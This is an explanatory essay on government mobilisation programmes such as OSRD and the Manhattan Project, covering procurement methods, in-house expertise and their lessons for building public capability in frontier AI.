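# State mobilisation programmes for transformative technologies and what they show about building public capability in frontier AI

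## What a state mobilisation programme is

A state mobilisation programme is a time-limited effort in which a government concentrates money, people and legal powers on one technology or a group of related problems. The best-known examples, both American, are the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Governments have organised comparable programmes for computing, the human genome and Covid-19 vaccines, with mixed results. Officials and researchers now argue over whether to start another for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

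*Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes what the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had in common. Each aimed at a single technological capability and ended once it was achieved. The federal government supplied all the research money, and the agency that paid for the technology also used it. Foray, Mowery and Nelson doubted that this was a good model for problems such as climate change, where many private parties decide whether to adopt a new technology. Many other programmes lack one or more of these features, so a definition based only on the time limit and the concentration of effort is more useful, because it includes programmes that disappointed as well as those that succeeded.

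In a mobilisation programme, the state sets a specific problem to solve, whereas ordinary research funding has no set end point. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, give most of their research money to universities, and the scientists who run the institutes have traditionally preferred basic work on how the body and its diseases function to programmes aimed narrowly at cures. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, describe crises as urgent, high-stakes and often unanticipated, and note that urgency forces a government to rely mostly on existing basic science. Mobilisation programmes also concentrate their spending in a shorter period. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) reports that the United States spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars)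 on energy technology research over 35 fiscal years, and $98 billion on Apollo over 14. At their peaks, Apollo took 2.2 per cent of federal spending and energy research took 0.5 per cent.

Regulation sets rules for what others do. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies training large AI models to share the results of their safety tests with the US government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) counts it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development up to that time. The order gave officials information but did not put the state in charge of any research.

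Nationalisation moves ownership of a company or industry to the state. In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved financially unviable in the market, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised in *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Trump had said in June that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, a milder step, as Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Neither step is a mobilisation programme by itself, since a change in ownership need not come with a goal or a deadline.

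The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that a government could shut down private frontier development without buying any companies if it monopolised the necessary chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges full nationalisation very unlikely in the United States because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the state's lack of recent practice. It expects a partnership with companies instead, which could still be a mobilisation programme if it had a time limit and a defined task.

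### How governments buy the work

Procurement means the rules and contracts by which a government buys goods, services or research. Much of it concerns who loses money when the work proves harder than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum whatever the job costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the government carries the risk of overruns.

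Suppose a firm expects a job to cost $100 million and wants a fee of $6 million, but the job ends up costing $150 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $106 million, the firm loses $44 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the government pays $156 million and the firm still earns its $6 million, provided officials agree to keep paying beyond the first estimate.

*FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 text of the main US procurement rules, makes fixed prices the default. Officials may reimburse a contractor's costs instead only when they cannot define the requirement well enough, or estimate its cost accurately enough, to fix a price, as is the case for much research on unproven technology. Under an executive order of April 2026, the head of an agency must also approve large contracts without a fixed price, starting at $10 million in most agencies and $100 million in the Department of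 Defense. The order exempts research and development as well as emergency responses, which covers much of what a mobilisation programme would buy. Officials may not use cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products and services, so an agency will usually pay a set price for an AI system already on general sale.

A letter of intent is a short written commitment that lets a contractor start work before the two sides sign the full contract. The current American form is the letter contract. The parties must normally agree final terms within 180 days or before the contractor has done 40 per cent of the work, whichever comes first. Until then, the government's liability is usually limited to half the estimated cost of the final contract. The buyer gains time but loses some bargaining power, because dropping a supplier who has already begun is awkward.

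An advance purchase is a commitment to buy a product before it exists or before regulators have approved it. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) analyses a similar arrangement, in which donors promise a fund that pays suppliers a set subsidy for each dose poor countries buy, until the money runs out. A $1.5 billion pilot used this method for pneumococcal vaccine. The method addresses what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has spent money on research and factories, a buyer can press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose, and a company that foresees this will not invest. Promising the subsidy beforehand removes that fear. The paper also finds that the best design differs markedly depending on how far the product has been developed.

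Other transaction agreements are US federal agreements exempt from most standard procurement rules. In 1989 Congress authorised the Defense Department's agency for breakthrough technologies to use them for research projects only. It has since extended that authority to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The agreements appeal mainly to companies that seldom sell to the government and dislike its intellectual property terms, delays and demand for a special accounting system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, reports in its audit *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that federal agencies had put at least $12.5 billion through them for the pandemic response by March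 2021, and that agencies gave the speed of awards as a major reason. Oversight is weaker than under standard contracts, which give officials a better view of what the contractor is spending. Of 18 weapon programmes in the 2025 audit that used the agreements for prototypes, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production.

### What the state can do for itself

In-house capacity is the expertise and facilities that a state holds itself rather than buys from contractors. The balance differs widely between fields. Foray and colleagues note that in most rich countries public laboratories and universities do most publicly funded agricultural research, while American defence research goes largely to firms and universities.

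The classic American statement on that balance is budget director David Bell's 1962 report on government research contracting. According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), Bell wanted to keep relying heavily on private contractors, but with enough competence inside government that a contractor's technical advice would not become the decision itself. The report found that this competence was eroding, partly because contractors were hiring away the people who had it. It recommended higher salaries, looser civil service rules, more authority for laboratory directors, and significant and challenging work for government laboratories. Bell also told Congress that officials discover which skills they need to keep only while developing something, so some in-house work has to overlap with the contractors' work, even though the overlap looks like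 waste in a budget. The Pentagon's budgeting reforms of the same decade instead favoured minimal overlap and a single lead contractor.

A buyer needs its own experts even when the seller has them. In *Contracting Fairness*, testimony to Congress, the public policy scholar Donald Kettl (2016) described a "smart buyer" as one who knows what it wants, chooses a good supplier and checks what it received, all of which takes skilled staff. Kettl found poor contract management in half of the 32 areas of government that GAO then rated most prone to waste and mismanagement. Kettl thought contracting can bring in expertise quickly and help an agency adapt to new problems, but worried that relying heavily on outsiders for long-term missions could weaken the state's ability to carry them out. Kettl's earlier book *Sharing Power* had argued that these problems grow as markets become less competitive,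 which is a warning for any technology with only a few capable suppliers.

Foray and colleagues summarise research on public procurement which found that buyers tend to do better when they specify how a product should perform than when they prescribe its design. But writing a good performance requirement takes a deep understanding of both the technology and the setting in which people will use it. Britain's National Audit Office makes a similar point in *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works*, urging departments to strengthen their "intelligent client function" and work out key requirements before they invite bids.

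The gap is already visible in AI purchasing. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five federal departments and agencies that auditors interviewed reported limited access to people such as data scientists and software engineers. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs said they had struggled even to set the criteria for comparing bids.

### Three measures of speed

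Dividing a programme's duration into three intervals shows where the time went, which the total alone does not. The intervals run from the political decision to the first contract, from that contract to a working result, and from that result to use.

The first interval is mostly administrative. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the standard rules can take two years, including up to a year for approvals. In the same report, GAO cites Stanford University researchers' estimate that the computing power used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months. At that pace, it would grow roughly 28-fold in two years. Letters of intent and other transaction agreements exist largely to shorten this interval.

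Contracting shortcuts help much less with the second interval, which depends on how hard the technical problem is. To shorten it, a government can fund several rival technical routes at once and accept that most of the money may go to routes that fail. Apollo had a known goal and enormous funds, but still took eight years from the funding decision in 1961 to the first landing in 1969.

Governments often keep poor records of the third interval. GAO found that the Defense Department cannot say how many of its prototypes under other transaction agreements led to production, because it does not systematically track the follow-on standard contracts. Delays at this stage can also start much earlier, when the contract is written. The US disaster agency, FEMA, bought an AI system for assessing storm and flood damage but could not share its results with state partners, because officials had not obtained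 the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract.

### Frontier AI and four things a state may want from it

The four main inputs for building a frontier model are compute, specialised researchers, very large amounts of data, and electricity for the data centres. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and developers measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips.

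Private companies lead in assembling these inputs. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to the Stanford figures in GAO's 2026 report. "Notable" is a broader class than "frontier", so companies' share of frontier models may well be higher. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, while Congress had recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the federal government. The two sums measure different things, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls this a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was much more involved.

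Public capability is what a state can do with frontier AI through its own staff, computers and rights of access. It can serve four aims, which have very different requirements.

A state that wants to test models needs skilled evaluators and access to the models, ideally before release, but it does not need to train its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, for example, evaluates the security of commercial systems. A state that wants to do research also needs scientists who are free to choose questions that companies neglect, and enough compute for them to run their own experiments.

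Using models is a different problem. US agencies already apply AI to disaster damage and veterans' benefit claims, and they can buy much of what they need. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that adoption also depends on reorganising offices, sharing data and deciding who is accountable for the results.

Building frontier models requires all four inputs at the largest scale, and even this aim can take several forms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a US national project could centralise all frontier development in the country or champion a single company, though it opposes such a project as dangerous and unlikely to succeed.

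A government can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. It could give every civil servant a chatbot and still have nobody able to check the supplier's safety claims, or run an excellent testing institute and still be years away from training a competitive model. People who say a country "needs a Manhattan Project for AI" often don't specify which of the four aims they mean.

### Five questions for every programme

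Programmes as different as a weapons project and a vaccine drive are hard to compare on cost or fame alone. Five questions make the comparison easier:

1. Who held the knowledge at the start?
2. How clear was the goal?
3. Who was the technology customer, meaning whoever would use or pay for the finished technology?
4. How was the work bought?
5. How long did it take, and what capacity remained afterwards?

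The second and third come from the Congressional Research Service, which also considered funding and the sense of threat in its 2009 comparison. Its figures are a good reason not to put money first. Between 1975 and 1980 the United States spent about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology research, the same as Apollo's annual average, but observers have generally judged the energy effort less successful. Apollo had one goal and one customer, the government, whereas the energy programmes had several goals that sometimes conflicted and depended on private buyers to adopt the results.

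The answer to the first question affects how much the state can dictate, because a government whose own scientists understand the technology can set terms that one dependent on its suppliers cannot. The answer to the fourth shows who carried the risk and whether the contracts suited work that nobody could yet specify.

The last question has two parts because a programme can move fast and still leave little behind. In all three American efforts that the Congressional Research Service compared, funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. A state's capability ten years later depends on whether it kept the laboratories, the staff and the rights to use what it had paid for.

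## 1940–1945: wartime research by contract

The United States organised much of its civilian science for the Second World War through one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). It paid universities and companies to work on radar, rockets, explosives, medicines and dozens of other military problems, and it managed early research on atomic fission until the Army took over in 1943. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, call it "many moonshots pursued all at once". OSRD had a time limit and an obvious customer in the armed forces, but it did not have a single goal, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did.

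### From eight people to a federal agency

In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee. Bush headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation, and had the support of the presidents of MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences. Bush and his supporters expected the war to reach the United States and thought the military was badly short of new weapons. Roosevelt approved the proposal on 12 June and formally created the committee on 27 June (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*).

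At first the committee's only staff were its eight members: Bush and the three presidents, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the federal patent commissioner, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. It drew on the president's discretionary budget and placed over 200 contracts in its first year. In June 1941 Roosevelt folded it into OSRD, a larger agency under Bush with regular funding from Congress. OSRD could develop inventions as well as research them, and it had a second branch for military medicine.

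At its peak OSRD had about 1,500 people, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees. Its annual budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. By mid-1946 it had spent over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts.

The committee decided from the start to contract out research rather than do it itself, a radical choice in 1940. The federal government then funded very little outside research except in agriculture. Foundations and industry financed most academic science, and many academics feared that public money would threaten their freedom (Gross and Sampat 2020, *America, Jump-Started*). Earlier plans for large-scale federal support had stalled over how to reconcile that freedom with accountability to taxpayers, until the war forced a settlement. Universities and company laboratories already had suitable people and equipment,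 and the committee preferred contractors that needed the fewest new staff, machines or buildings. Contracting also fitted Bush's promise to the War and Navy Departments that the new body would supplement their own research, not replace it.

The committee first had to find out who could do what, so in the summer of 1940 it surveyed universities about their facilities, researchers and work already under way. Staff called the list "the Bible" and kept adding to it throughout the war. After Pearl Harbor the agency also surveyed industrial laboratories, mainly to find firms that could handle the later stages of a device's development and perhaps manufacture it.

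Scientists led OSRD at every level, so the agency was a "smart buyer" in Kettl's sense from the start. But most of that in-house expertise was temporary. The people who judged proposals came from the same universities and companies that received the contracts, and expected to return. Bush argued in a foreword to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the agency's official history, that temporary government staff can take chances that permanent staff cannot.

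### From an idea to a contract

An idea for a weapon or device could come from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. A section, which was a small group of specialists in one subject, first turned the idea into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings and sent them to Bush for a final decision. Anyone with an urgent request could go directly to Bush, who could authorise it immediately.

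Once Bush had agreed, OSRD could send a letter of intent. Contractors almost always started work under these letters, weeks or months before they signed a contract. Contracts typically lasted only six months. The contractor agreed to investigate a specific problem and submit a final report by a set date, but was free to choose the method. Both sides understood that OSRD would extend the contract if the work was going well.

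OSRD was in effect buying research effort rather than a specified product, which made sense when nobody could say in advance what the product would look like. The contracts' loose wording left the agency little to enforce if results disappointed. Their short terms protected it, because it could decline to renew, and so did close contact during the work. Military liaison officers followed individual projects, passed on information from the services and helped to arrange field tests.

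In the medical branch, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than thirty expert committees of the National Research Council reviewed them and gave each a letter grade. The branch usually funded what the reviewers recommended. This was the first sustained, large-scale use of peer review in biomedical research.

OSRD also found that its work had to continue after a prototype succeeded. One of its offices looked for manufacturers that could make enough units for a field test, which could be a single radar set or thousands of rockets. Military testers often misused the new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from a trial, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field. These scientists also helped troops install and operate the finished equipment, and discouraged them from using it for jobs it could not do.

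### Overheads and patents

OSRD repaid universities and firms for overheads, such as building maintenance and administrators' pay, as well as the direct costs of research, which was new at the time. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives the overhead rates as 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms, high enough to make lending their best staff worthwhile. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, described companies as doing the research at cost. The arrangement therefore resembled a cost-plus contract without a separate fee, and a company's hope of later profit depended heavily on who would own its inventions.

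The committee's first contracts gave it sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would hold the title. Several firms refused to sign. If a radio company had spent years and its own money developing a receiver, then adapted it slightly for the Army under one of these contracts, the government could take the patent on the adapted version, license it to a competitor and refuse the company a licence. Stewart later conceded that the clause left contractors entirely dependent on the government's judgement.

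After long negotiations the two sides agreed on a second version, which became known as the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention. The government received a permanent, royalty-free licence to make and use the invention for military and other national defence purposes. It had wanted a licence for all government uses but did not get one, so civilian agencies had no automatic right to use inventions that public money had paid for. Contractors had to report every invention, and if they chose not to patent one, the government could patent it and give them a free licence in return.

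OSRD kept the original clause as the "short form". It used this where the state had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as in the big university laboratories, and for medical research, where doctors and scientists already disapproved of patenting. The short form covered 86 per cent of radar spending. But many companies in the malaria programme never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of this clause, and submitted their compounds in confidence instead.

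Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected to the long form on principle, because it turned the results of public research into private property. He also believed the policy slowed wartime technology. The refusals suggest the committee had little choice but to use the long form if it wanted the leading companies quickly. It was asking them to divert their best people from their own projects, and in 1940 the country was not yet at war.

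### Radar in one laboratory

The physics of radar was well known before the war, but equipment operating at very high frequencies was too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British scientific mission brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. This compact device generates powerful microwaves and made much better radar possible. The committee set up a laboratory at MIT to exploit it and named it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience, could attract more, and was close to the sea and an airport for testing. Its president also sat on the committee, which may have influenced the choice.

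Work began with about 20 scientists on 10 November 1940, five months after Roosevelt approved Bush's plan and several months before MIT had a final contract. By January 1941 they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory eventually employed about 4,000 people and supported research on more than 100 radar systems.

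OSRD kept most of its radar work in one laboratory because the parts of a radar system depend on one another. When someone suggested dividing the laboratory among several universities, the committee decided that this would reduce efficiency and complicate coordination and security. It did move research on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people. Of the $156.9 million that OSRD committed to radar through 183 contracts, MIT received 65 per cent and Harvard 10 per cent.

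The slowest step was moving from a working set to mass production. OSRD had expected to hand a rough model to a manufacturer and leave the rest to the company. But very few firms knew how to build radar, they were busy with other war orders, and hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications and test equipment. Instead, companies sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device and prepare drawings, and the laboratory's researchers kept working on it until the production process was designed. By 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion of radar, roughly 19 times what OSRD had committed to the research. Orders on that scale gave manufacturers a reason to learn an unfamiliar technology.

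### Penicillin and the failed synthetic route

Penicillin also came from Britain. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and an Oxford team under Howard Florey and Ernest Chain purified the active substance a decade later. They could not make enough for human trials, and British drug companies were too stretched by the war to help. Florey went to the United States in 1941 and got help from OSRD's medical branch and a Department of Agriculture laboratory that already knew how to grow mould at high yield. The laboratory's ordinary in-house capacity proved valuable for a purpose nobody had planned.

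The medical branch backed two ways of making penicillin. The first was to get much more of it out of the mould, and the second was to work out the molecule's structure and synthesise it chemically. The first was mainly a production problem, and companies paid for their own work on it. Late in 1941 officials brought together four reluctant companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, and tried to persuade them with early evidence that the drug worked. Officials also passed technical information between the firms and negotiated waivers so that cooperation would not bring antitrust cases. The War Production Board, which controlled industrial supplies, helped the firms get equipment.

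OSRD committed just $2.4 million of its own money to natural penicillin, less than 2 per cent of the radar figure, and spent it mostly on clinical trials. Its medical branch obtained the scarce drug from manufacturers, at first free and later at cost, and expert advisers distributed it to hospitals that promised detailed case reports in return. The advisers eventually received reports on over 10,000 patients. These results created the demand that justified large factories, and the War Production Board then recruited 20 firms to expand production, with some public help for construction.

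Monthly penicillin output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so this was enough to treat about 40 patients a month in 1942 and nearly 650,000 in June 1945. The cost of treating a patient fell from about $200 to under $10.

OSRD's effort to synthesise penicillin failed. Its medical branch enlisted nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture, and some scientists promised results within months. Several companies were already working on synthesis, so they received unfunded token contracts, mainly to make it easier to share information and license patents. The chemistry proved harder than expected, British and American groups shared too little of what they knew, and researchers struggled to get enough penicillin to study. OSRD closed the programme once natural production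 had succeeded.

The contracts for synthesising penicillin totalled only $0.4 million, which made them inexpensive insurance in case fermentation failed. The knowledge they produced later helped chemists develop the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s. But the contracts may also have slowed investment in fermentation, because companies reportedly feared that their plants would become worthless if the chemists succeeded. Funding parallel approaches protects the government if one fails, but it can make each supplier less willing to invest its own money.

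The search for malaria drugs had a less satisfying result. With OSRD's support, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on people. One product was chloroquine, which became a very important treatment after the war but arrived too late for the troops. The troops relied on atabrine, a German drug that had been on sale in the United States before the war. The programme helped establish that atabrine was safe and effective, and malaria among soldiers had fallen sharply by 1944.

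### Rivals, favourites and friendly witnesses

OSRD worked alongside other American military research organisations. One of them, the Naval Research Laboratory, regarded Bush's committee as a competitor, and Bush bypassed it by winning the support of other Navy offices. Within OSRD, the radar and gunnery divisions both claimed the work on aiming guns by radar. The divisions settled one dispute of this kind by setting up a joint venture, and Bush settled another by imposing a decision. The services also rotated their liaison officers so often that projects kept losing their military contacts, a problem OSRD reduced but never solved.

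OSRD concentrated its funding in a few institutions. Gross and Sampat calculate that ten institutions received 60 per cent of the money, and that MIT, Harvard and Caltech together received nearly half. All three had people among the agency's leaders. The ten largest company contractors shared only 12.5 per cent. Bush's colleagues had expected criticism for this concentration but put performance first. Kilgore argued that they were neglecting small firms, independent inventors and less famous universities, and witnesses told a Senate committee that the country had research capacity which OSRD was not using. It is impossible to say whether spreading the money more widely would have worked as well, since nobody tried it.

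The people who ran OSRD also wrote much of its history. Stewart published its administrative history, Baxter was its official historian, and James Conant, the Harvard president who became Bush's deputy, also wrote about it. Bush helped draft the letter in which Roosevelt asked him what lessons the agency held for peacetime. Gross and Sampat rely on several of these accounts but warn readers to treat them with caution, because the writers had their own plans for post-war science policy.

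In his 1946 foreword to Baxter, Bush admitted to "blocked programs, and futile efforts" but dismissed them as incidents on the way to an effective partnership. His 1968 foreword attributes OSRD's success to its independence from the military and offers the proximity fuze as the best evidence. The fuze was a tiny radio set that detonated a shell when it came close to an aircraft or other target. The idea sounded absurd, and Bush was sure that conventional military channels would never have produced it. The fuze worked, and the armed forces used such shells by the million. His claim that the military would not have developed it without OSRD is much harder to check, and Bush had a strong reason to believe it because he ran OSRD.

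### What the contracts left behind

OSRD closed in 1947. Bush and Kilgore both wanted a single civilian agency to succeed it, but Bush wanted it to be run by scientists and to concentrate on basic research, while Kilgore wanted political control, applied work and a wide geographical spread. Congress argued for five years before it created the National Science Foundation in 1950. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of the remaining contracts, and some of these agencies adopted OSRD's practices on overheads and patents.

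The best evidence on the longer-term effects comes from the published version of the patent study, *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023). It uses archival records of 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, somewhat fewer than the 2,500 in the same scholars' history of the agency. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster they worked out what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from OSRD's money, and then followed all patenting there from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their main equation is:

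log(patents) = β × log(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, such as Boston always patenting more than a small town, and the year effect removes national rises and falls in patenting. Gross and Sampat estimated β separately for each year, so the estimates show how far the patenting gap between heavily funded clusters and the rest widened over time.

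Before 1940, clusters that would later receive a lot of money from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were growing no faster than the others. Patenting jumped during the war, fell back briefly and then climbed for decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20 per cent more patents by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD work.

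OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the figures could partly reflect places and technologies that were about to grow rapidly anyway. This is less likely because the trends matched before the war and officials chose projects for their military value, not their commercial promise. Gross and Sampat also tested whether wartime equipment orders, rather than research contracts, caused the growth, and found little support for this. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, but it is unusually good for a question of this kind.

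The gains came entirely from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. Patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, so some of the growth elsewhere may have been research that moved. To see whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with that of Britain and France, allowing for how each country did in technologies that OSRD had not funded. This helps to separate the effect of OSRD funding from general war damage in Europe. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most, American patenting was over 40 per cent higher after the war than the comparison would predict.

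Most of the later growth came from organisations that had never worked for OSRD and from patents that did not cite its inventions. The growth also did not depend on continued federal research money in the same places. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work drew in firms and skilled people, who then attracted others. Secrecy hindered this in some fields. According to Gross and Sampat's summary, Gross found that wartime secrecy orders on patent applications drove firms that did not supply the government away from the affected subjects and held back further invention.

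Patents, however, measure a country's ability to invent rather than its government's own capability. The study's one result relevant to government capability is that counties with more OSRD work were more likely to host federally funded research centres after the war. Two of the laboratories that OSRD funded, Caltech's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, are still operating.

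## 1942–1949: the atomic bomb projects

The Manhattan Project began as a few small university contracts and outgrew OSRD, becoming an Army construction programme that employed about 125,000 people at its peak. People who want a crash programme for another technology often have the project in mind, but they tend to remember only its last three years.

### A slow start

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would use one in a bomb. Scientists first approached the Army and the Navy, which offered no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write a letter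 of warning, which reached President Roosevelt in October 1939.

Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for graphite and uranium oxide. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010), the physicist Enrico Fermi needed these for experiments on chain reactions, but thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

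There were good reasons for doubt. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in a uranium bomb. It is chemically identical to the rest, so it has to be separated using a tiny difference in weight. One laboratory instrument of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate a gram. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent, or about 51 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much would have taken over 7 tonnes of natural uranium, even with no waste.

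When Bush's committee took over the work in June 1940, its leaders disagreed about whether fission deserved wartime funding. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. In May 1941 the reviewers reported that a bomb was possible, but not before 1945. In July a second panel, which looked at the engineering, could not promise any immediate applications.

British scientists were much more definite. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had realised that a bomb must use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Americans missed this for two years. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, which the British government had set up to study whether a bomb was feasible, estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough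 and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

Historians disagree about how these results reached American decision-makers. Ord writes that Briggs filed the British report away until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to ask why nobody had responded. Gosling writes that Bush read a draft in July, within days of the second disappointing review. Ord also lists Bush among those who held the programme back, whereas Gosling describes him as a practical manager waiting for evidence that the work could affect the war. Both treat the British findings as the turning point.

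On 9 October 1941 Bush took those findings to Roosevelt, who told him to pursue research and development as quickly as possible but to get further permission before starting production. A third American review broadly confirmed the British conclusions in November. Roosevelt approved full-scale factories on 28 December 1942, nearly three and a half years after Einstein's letter. The first test came only two and a half years later. Ord calculates that the government spent $15 million in the first three years of the programme and more than a hundred times as much in the last three.

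### Five ways to make bomb material

By May 1942 OSRD was funding five ways of producing material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235, and the other two made plutonium, an element that American chemists had identified in early 1941. In a reactor (then called a pile), some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. A pile needs a substance to slow the neutrons down, and the two plutonium methods used different ones.

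| Method | How it worked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules of uranium gas pass through a porous barrier slightly more readily | Built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder pushes heavier molecules outwards | Cancelled in November 1942 |
| Electromagnetic | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter atoms more | Built at Oak Ridge |
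| Graphite pile | Graphite slows the neutrons | Built at Hanford, Washington |
| Heavy-water pile | Water with a heavier form of hydrogen slows the neutrons | Dropped in 1943 |

The scientists in charge could not tell which of the five methods was best, so they proposed pilot plants for all of them before anyone had shown that any would work on a large scale. A pilot plant is a small trial factory, which a company would normally build only once the laboratory process was sound. Gross and Sampat explain that the scientists did not wait because they believed that Germany was probably working on a bomb too and that even a short delay could be catastrophic.

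In November 1942 the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking the prototypes, and decided to take the main remaining methods straight to full scale. On 1 December the Army told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction a day later. The experimental pile was so weak that it would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

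DuPont still insisted on a trial reactor at Oak Ridge, but the uranium plants had no equivalent trial. In the electromagnetic plant, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. The first four production lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. At the start of 1944, nobody could make a good enough barrier for the half-mile-long gaseous diffusion plant.

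The project got help from thermal diffusion, a method the Uranium Committee had rejected in 1940, which separates isotopes in the space between a hot pipe and a cold one. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested using it for the first stage of enrichment. The Army gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with more than twenty times as many columns as Abelson's. The separation methods had been competing alternatives, but the project now used them as successive steps in one process.

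This is strong evidence for funding parallel approaches, but the centrifuge shows how easily officials can drop the wrong one. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges working after the war with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime engineers settled on a basic design too soon and then only adjusted it.

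### How the Army bought the work

OSRD could manage research but had no experience of building factories on this scale. In mid-1942 Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over construction, site selection and the supply of materials. OSRD kept the university research until 1 May 1943, when it transferred that too. By then it had written over 100 fission contracts totalling $19 million, less than 1 per cent of the project's eventual cost.

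The Army's first choice to run the project, Colonel James Marshall, knew nothing of nuclear physics and delayed buying the Tennessee site to study it further. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had managed the Pentagon's construction, in overall command. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority rating for materials. Given severe wartime shortages, that rating could matter more than money. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

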